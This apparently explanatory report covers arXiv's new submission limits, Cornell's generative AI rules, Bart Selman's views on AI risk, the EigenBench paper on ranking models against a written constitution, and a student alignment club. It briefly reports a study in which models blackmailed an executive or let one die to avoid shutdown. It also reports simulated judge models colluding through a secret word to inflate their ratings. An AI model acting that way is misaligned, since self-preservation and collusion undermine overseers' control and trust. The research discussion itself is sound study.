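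Much alignment research has instead appeared on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Jan Brauner argued on LessWrong in 2022 that many such posts should also go on arXiv, because academics rarely read the forums and a preprint is easier to find and cite. But a forum post takes less time to write, can present a half-formed idea, and may get detailed criticism within hours. An author can get most of the benefits of each by posting in both places, if they have time to turn the post into a paper and arXiv's moderators accept it.

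That second condition has become harder to meet. On 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Review articles summarise existing research, and position papers argue for an opinion. Language models had made both "fast and easy to write", according to the announcement quoted by 404 Media. The Decoder notes that neither had been an official content type, but moderators had accepted them at their discretion. The change did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. But a conceptual argument about alignment can look a lot like a position paper, so the rule probably pushes some of that work back to the forums.

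### Bans and the two-paper limit

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. Authors may still use AI. The ban applies when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that do not exist and leftover instructions from the model to fill in the real numbers. The journalist Anthony Ha reported that one offence is enough, though a moderator must flag it and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal.

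Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The ban also catches only careless authors, since someone who checks the references and deletes the model's notes can still submit a worthless paper.

The next measure limited quantity. Since 1 October 2026 each person has been able to submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. There used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, she explained, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went far beyond it. The numbers had outgrown that approach:

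| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The September 2026 papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so other people's papers could wait days or weeks. Moderators were also seeing more papers with very little content and more studies split into several articles. Singh (2025) wrote after visiting Ginsparg at Cornell that presentation no longer means what it used to.

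Submissions still rose, to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If everyone kept to two papers, at least 21,000 people submitted that month. A per-person limit cannot do much about growth in the number of people submitting. The cap may still have helped, since the total does not show how many papers were poor or how long moderators spent on them.

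The cap affects honest authors who work alone more than those with co-authors, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to everyone named on it. Large collaborations can therefore take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. A laboratory with five papers and five people to submit them faces no delay. A mathematician who finishes five papers alone in October can post two that month, two in November and the last in December, and someone else may publish the same result in the meantime. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to hold back anything a moderator might dislike.

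The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that arXiv has let its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record each month, just when AI tools let researchers get from a question to a result in days. She disclosed that she wrote her post with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Some of the most prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were explanations for their output.

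Avasthi is right that the cap treats a good third paper the same as a bad one. But moderators' time is scarce, and if a few people use up most of it, honest authors have to wait longer. The cap seems defensible as a temporary measure. It would be easier to defend if arXiv exempted people with a long record of sound papers, who are the least likely to waste a moderator's time.

### Cornell's rules on generative AI

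Cornell's instructors faced a similar problem with essays. The university published three committee reports on generative AI between July 2023 and January 2024, covering teaching, research and administration. Kavita Bala, now the provost, co-chaired the teaching committee, which advised each instructor to choose a policy and explain it to students:

- Prohibit generative AI where it would keep students from learning skills they will need later.
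- Allow it with attribution where it is useful, with the student responsible for the accuracy of the result.
- Encourage it where it frees students to work on something more advanced.

The committee advised against using automatic detectors to catch cheating. Suppose students wrote 90 out of 100 essays themselves and a language model wrote the other ten. A detector that is right 90% of the time, about the accuracy that Kreps and Kriner cited in 2023, would flag nine of the model's essays and nine of the students' own, so half of its accusations would be false. The errors may also fall mainly on particular students, such as non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tried seven detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and on average the detectors flagged 61% of them as machine-written.

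The December 2023 research report allowed researchers to use generative AI but said they should keep confidential material out of public tools, verify the output, disclose their use, and take responsibility for the result. arXiv similarly lets authors use AI as long as they disclose it and take responsibility for the paper. The report on administration followed in January 2024. Under Cornell's guidelines for staff, people are accountable for their work whatever tool they used, and must not enter confidential or regulated data into public AI tools.

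The committee reports are advisory, but students must follow Cornell's Code of Academic Integrity, under which submitting work for credit indicates that it is the student's own, and the rules of each course. A programming course and a writing seminar can therefore set different AI policies, as they probably should, though a student taking five courses may have five policies to keep track of. An instructor who bans AI also has no reliable way to prove that someone used it.

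Some instructors have changed their assignments instead. Grit Matthias Phelps, who teaches German at Cornell, began having students write on manual typewriters in 2023 after receiving too many grammatically perfect assignments. Writing in class lets instructors verify who wrote the text, but it cannot replace a month-long research paper.

Cornell's additions in 2026 were mostly about teaching people to use AI. The university presented an AI strategy to the Student Assembly, which undergraduates elect, and added an open course, INFO 1720, and a faculty fellowship. These additions, along with the free accounts in its two-year pilot for researchers, will make AI tools more common on campus and make it harder for instructors who prohibit them to enforce their rules.

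## Research and student organising on risks from advanced AI

Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, was discussing the long-term risks of AI with other researchers in 2008, when most of them thought it was too early to worry. The mathematician Lionel Levine started working on the subject later. He works with students, some of whom are also active in the campus club, Cornell AI Alignment (CAIA).

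### Bart Selman on long-term risk

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI on society. Selman chaired it with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The panel met at Asilomar in California and was modelled on the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on limits to recombinant DNA experiments. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, that the panel wanted careful study but saw no need for urgent action. Warnings about AI came from outside the field, and researchers found them alarmist.

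By the time of the slides, many researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work, which few people in the field had expected. Programs for planning and reasoning had always needed someone to supply a description of the surroundings, and neural networks could now produce one from a camera or a microphone.

Selman thought researchers could agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but not the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed and had ordinary uses. Biologists in 1975 could also physically contain their experiments. For AI, he preferred safeguards inside the system, either provable limits on what it can do or a separate AI module that monitors it. He noted that such limits are hard to prove when the system must work in surroundings nobody can describe in advance.

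Selman also co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre led by Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. After a second Asilomar conference in 2017, he told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that participants now agreed much more about the importance of AI safety.

Selman gave his fullest account in May 2021, as president of AAAI, in the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*. He guessed that human-level general AI was 20 to 25 years away, but added that he had learned never to say what deep learning can't do, because a few years later it can. He considered runaway AI a real existential threat on an unclear timescale, and expected more immediate problems, such as AI systems that break into computer networks, to get most of the attention.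 His biggest short-term worry was that the companies with the best AI and the most data would keep most of the benefits. He thought autonomous weapons could be as bad as nuclear ones, and wanted treaties to control them.

Selman's own research gave him a reason to take alignment seriously. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse to marked squares. Traditional planning programs could solve puzzles needing about 100 pushes, and Selman's group trained a neural network that solved puzzles needing 1,500 to 2,000. A person learns within a minute that a box in a corner is stuck, but the network hadn't learned this as a general rule and would push a box into any corner it hadn't encountered in training. A system can therefore pass a very hard test while missing something so obvious that nobody thought to check it. If it were missing a moral rule, it could do well on its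 objective and still do harm.

Selman was less worried about a superintelligence that outdoes people at everything. He expected it to beat people at chess and mathematics, but thought it might do no better than they do at solving income inequality. He called the risk of such a system turning on people manageable. This is not very reassuring, because an AI that was good enough at breaking into computers, a threat he had listed himself, could be dangerous without being good at politics.

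Selman also said that countries are not in a zero-sum race, because better healthcare in China takes nothing away from the United States. The interviewer asked why a country would share an invention that made all later inventions for it. Selman replied that science has no last invention, and that rivals would still have nuclear weapons. His healthcare point seems right, but by bringing up nuclear weapons he concedes that a race could end in threats.

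He worried that AI might become so profitable that companies would give alignment low priority. He also complained that alignment researchers gloss over the question of whose values to use, even though people disagree within a single country. But he did not want fear of the risks to stop useful work, and thought the public heard too little about the benefits.

More recently, in a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Selman argued for spending research money on existential risks because nobody can fully foresee where AI is going. In *The State of AI*, his slides for a May 2024 National Science Board panel, Selman (2024) described an "incredible acceleration of progress" and called language models a "telescope for the human mind".

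### Lionel Levine and EigenBench

As a mathematician, Levine studies how large-scale patterns arise from simple random rules. One of his subjects is Activated Random Walk, in which particles wander, fall asleep, and wake when another particle lands on them. His talk *Math for AI Safety* (2024), given in Cambridge, England, was about what mathematicians can contribute. He used Activated Random Walk as its running example to show where language models succeed and fail at reasoning and coding. He has also taught a Cornell course with the same name as the talk. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $342,645 to Cornell for his alignment research.

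Part of that research avoids Selman's question of whose values to use by letting the user decide. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, the colleagues being Levine and two others at Cornell, presented a way to score language models against any constitution, meaning a written list of values or criteria. It works like this:

1. Someone writes the constitution. The one for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, such as preferring the answer that seems to come from "actual caring rather than performative concern".
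2. Two models answer the same scenario, usually a question from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit. They do not see the constitution.
3. Another model acts as judge. It comments on each answer in light of the constitution, then picks the better one or declares a tie, criterion by criterion. It compares them in both orders, and if its preference flips, the result counts as a tie.
4. A statistical model turns thousands of these comparisons into strengths. If judge i gives models j and k the strengths s_ij and s_ik, then, ties aside, it prefers j with probability s_ij/(s_ij + s_ik). Each strength depends on the answering model's disposition and on what the judge pays attention to.
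5. The strengths give a trust matrix T. The entry T_ij is the estimated chance that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of all, so each row adds up to 1.
6. The scores t are the solution of t = tT, scaled to add up to 1.

The last step gives a model a high score if high-scoring judges rate it highly. The idea goes back to Kleinberg's method for ranking web pages by their links, by way of a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. One way to interpret the score is to suppose that the models take turns as judge, and each judge hands over to the model whose answer it rates highest. A model's score is then the share of time it spends as judge in the long run.

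Take two models, A and B. As judge, A prefers its own answer 60% of the time and B's 40%, while B prefers A's answer 20% of the time and its own 80%:

T = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]

A's score must satisfy t_A = 0.6t_A + 0.2t_B, so t_B = 2t_A, and t = (1/3, 2/3). Chang and colleagues convert scores to chess-style ratings with the formula 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Nt), where N is the number of models, which gives A about 1430 and B about 1550. If both judges counted equally, the scores would be 0.4 and 0.6 and the ratings about 1461 and 1532. The weighting helps B because B's judgments count for more and B rates its own answers highly. EigenBench hides from the judges which model wrote each answer, but a model could still favour its own style.

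For the main test, Chang and colleagues collected about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios for eight models from 2025. On kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with a score of 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435, so Gemini's judgments carried about twice as much weight as Llama's. The models' ratings of themselves were a poor guide to their rankings. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks of the eight and came third.

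The ratings do change when a model or its instructions are deliberately altered. A small Llama model had the lowest of six ratings on a constitution about being loving, at 1426. Its rating rose to 1579 with the constitution in its instructions, and a version trained on the constitution was rated 1573.

In another test, five models each played five personas, including a Taoist, a utilitarian and a corporate one. Differences between models explained 21% of the variance in the scores, and Chang and colleagues attributed the other 79% to the persona. But they calculated the 79% as all the variance left after averaging each model's scores, so it also includes cases where a persona affected one model more than another. Even so, a model's instructions evidently mattered much more than which company made it.

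### How far to trust the scores

Because judgments of kindness have no correct answers to check against, Chang and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of seven people, including some of the paper's co-authors. They measured disagreement between any two judges by adding up the differences in how much trust each gave to the eight models, with 0 meaning perfect agreement and 2 the maximum disagreement. The average was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model, so they concluded that models approximate human judgments about as well as people approximate each other's.

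The figure for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it rises to 0.366, so people were closer to the models than to one another. That may be partly noise, as each person's scores rest on only about 400 comparisons. A distance of 0.31 also does not indicate close agreement, because a judge who trusted all eight models equally would be only about 0.19 away from EigenBench's own kindness scores.

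The second check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that do have right answers. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without seeing the key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, a Kendall's tau of about 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random rankings. Random rankings almost never come that close to the true one. However, 11 of the 12 swaps are among the nine best models, and for those nine alone tau is only about 0.39. The method separated strong models from weak ones well but ordered the strong ones much less reliably. Shared mistakes may be one reason, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

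GPQA is also a weak test of the premise behind the weighting, which is that better-aligned models are better judges of alignment. Answering a physics question takes much the same knowledge as judging an answer to it, so the premise is almost bound to hold there. It may not hold for values, since a model with no conservative leanings might still apply a conservative constitution well. Chang and colleagues think kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but doubt that plainspoken models are better judges of plainspokenness. Their human study could have tested this by checking whether the highest-rated models agreed with people most, but they reported only an average over all eight.

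The choice of scenarios also affects the ratings. Among five models, Grok 4 came fourth for kindness on the Reddit questions, with a rating of 1468, and second on prompts that people had written for AI assistants, with 1559. The wording of the constitution had less effect. When five models each wrote a version of a conservative constitution, the standard deviation of each model's rating was at most 16 points.

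A developer could also try to cheat by training its models to include a secret word in their answers and vote for any answer containing it. Chang and colleagues simulated this by instructing copies of a model to do so. The copies' ratings rose quickly as their number grew, though the other models kept roughly the same ratings relative to one another. The copies did not always follow the instructions. With more forceful instructions, they would probably dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

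EigenBench's most important limit for safety is that it measures average behaviour. A model that was kind in 999 scenarios and dangerous in the thousandth would lose hardly any points. Selman's Sokoban network would also have looked excellent on average. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and reasonably argue that average behaviour has had too little attention and will matter more as large numbers of AI agents interact. But EigenBench cannot replace a search for rare, catastrophic failures. It is probably most useful for checking whether training has moved a model towards the values its developers intended, as with the Llama model.

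### Cornell AI Alignment and the RAISE Act

The paper's first author, Jonathn Chang, a doctoral student in applied mathematics, has also led meetings of CAIA. The club runs an introductory fellowship, a more technical reading group, workshops and socials, and it supports students' own research. According to Cornell AI Alignment, the fellowship covers these topics:

- Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a neural network.
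- Learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training.
- Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but turns out to be the wrong one elsewhere.
- Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when its trainers cannot check.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities.

Cornell AI Alignment's *G-Body Meeting 10/22*, in October 2025, was a typical session. Chang and a second-year undergraduate who had been through the fellowship led a discussion of Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment". In simulated scenarios, Claude and other models blackmailed a company executive, or left one to die in a room with too little oxygen, to avoid being shut down.

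At Cornell AI Alignment's *AI Interpretability Mini-Hackathon*, small groups trained a type of classifier called a probe to detect, from a language model's internal activity, whether a statement was true. They then compared the probe's results with the model's own answers. The simplest kind of probe works much like a perceptron.

The club has also hosted Caleb Biddulph, a former Google engineer and co-author of a paper on a training method called MONA. The method rewards an AI for each step an overseer approves of, regardless of how the whole plan turns out, so the AI gains nothing from a long scheme whose purpose the overseer cannot see.

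The club's events are small. Its pages list 9 people at the spring 2026 open house, 11 at the hackathon, 15 at a dinner in October 2025, and 18 each at Biddulph's talk and the session on agentic misalignment. Attendance may not be the best measure of the club, since a few committed students can do a lot of research. EigenBench earned a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, where most accepted papers get only a poster.

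CAIA also canvassed for New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to publish their plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It is impossible to say how much the students' canvassing helped.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the act in the State Assembly, is a Cornell graduate. A student backed him in The Cornell Daily Sun when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

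WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that political groups linked to AI companies had spent heavily on advertising in the race, and City & State (2026) counted OpenAI among the night's winners. But the result is weak evidence that voters rejected AI regulation or that the advertisements worked. Lasher also had the support of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and of Hochul, his former boss, who had signed Bores's bill six months earlier.

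### Effective altruism at Cornell

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI risk a top priority. Biddulph was the founding president of Cornell's EA group, according to Cornell AI Alignment's *Investigating RL for Interpretability with Caleb Biddulph (MATS, Google Gemini)*. Coleman Snell, a later president, served for three years and had stepped down by April 2024 to work on AI governance full time. The group must therefore have existed by spring 2021, though its exact founding date is unclear. As a student, Snell also ran a podcast and video channel on existential risk with a production team in Ithaca.

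An undated directory entry by Cornell Effective Altruism describes weekly discussions of topics "ranging from population ethics to AI to career plans". These meetings seem to have stopped sometime after Snell left. In *Hit Me Up If You Go to Cornell University*, Birnbaum wrote that Cornell had "no EA presence" and offered to help anyone who would start a group. He was then a third-year student running the University of Chicago's group, so the post dates from between mid-2025 and early March 2026. He was writing from another campus and trying to recruit an organiser, so he may have missed an informal group, but no public record shows meetings in that period.

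CAIA met regularly in the autumn of 2025, so AI safety organising continued at Cornell when the broader movement had little or no visible presence there. The movement still had some influence through Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to it, which helped pay for EigenBench.

The EA group appears to be coming back. *College EA Meetups Everywhere* (2026), a list on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a Cornell meeting with three organisers, scheduled for 26 September 2026 in the student union, Willard Straight Hall.
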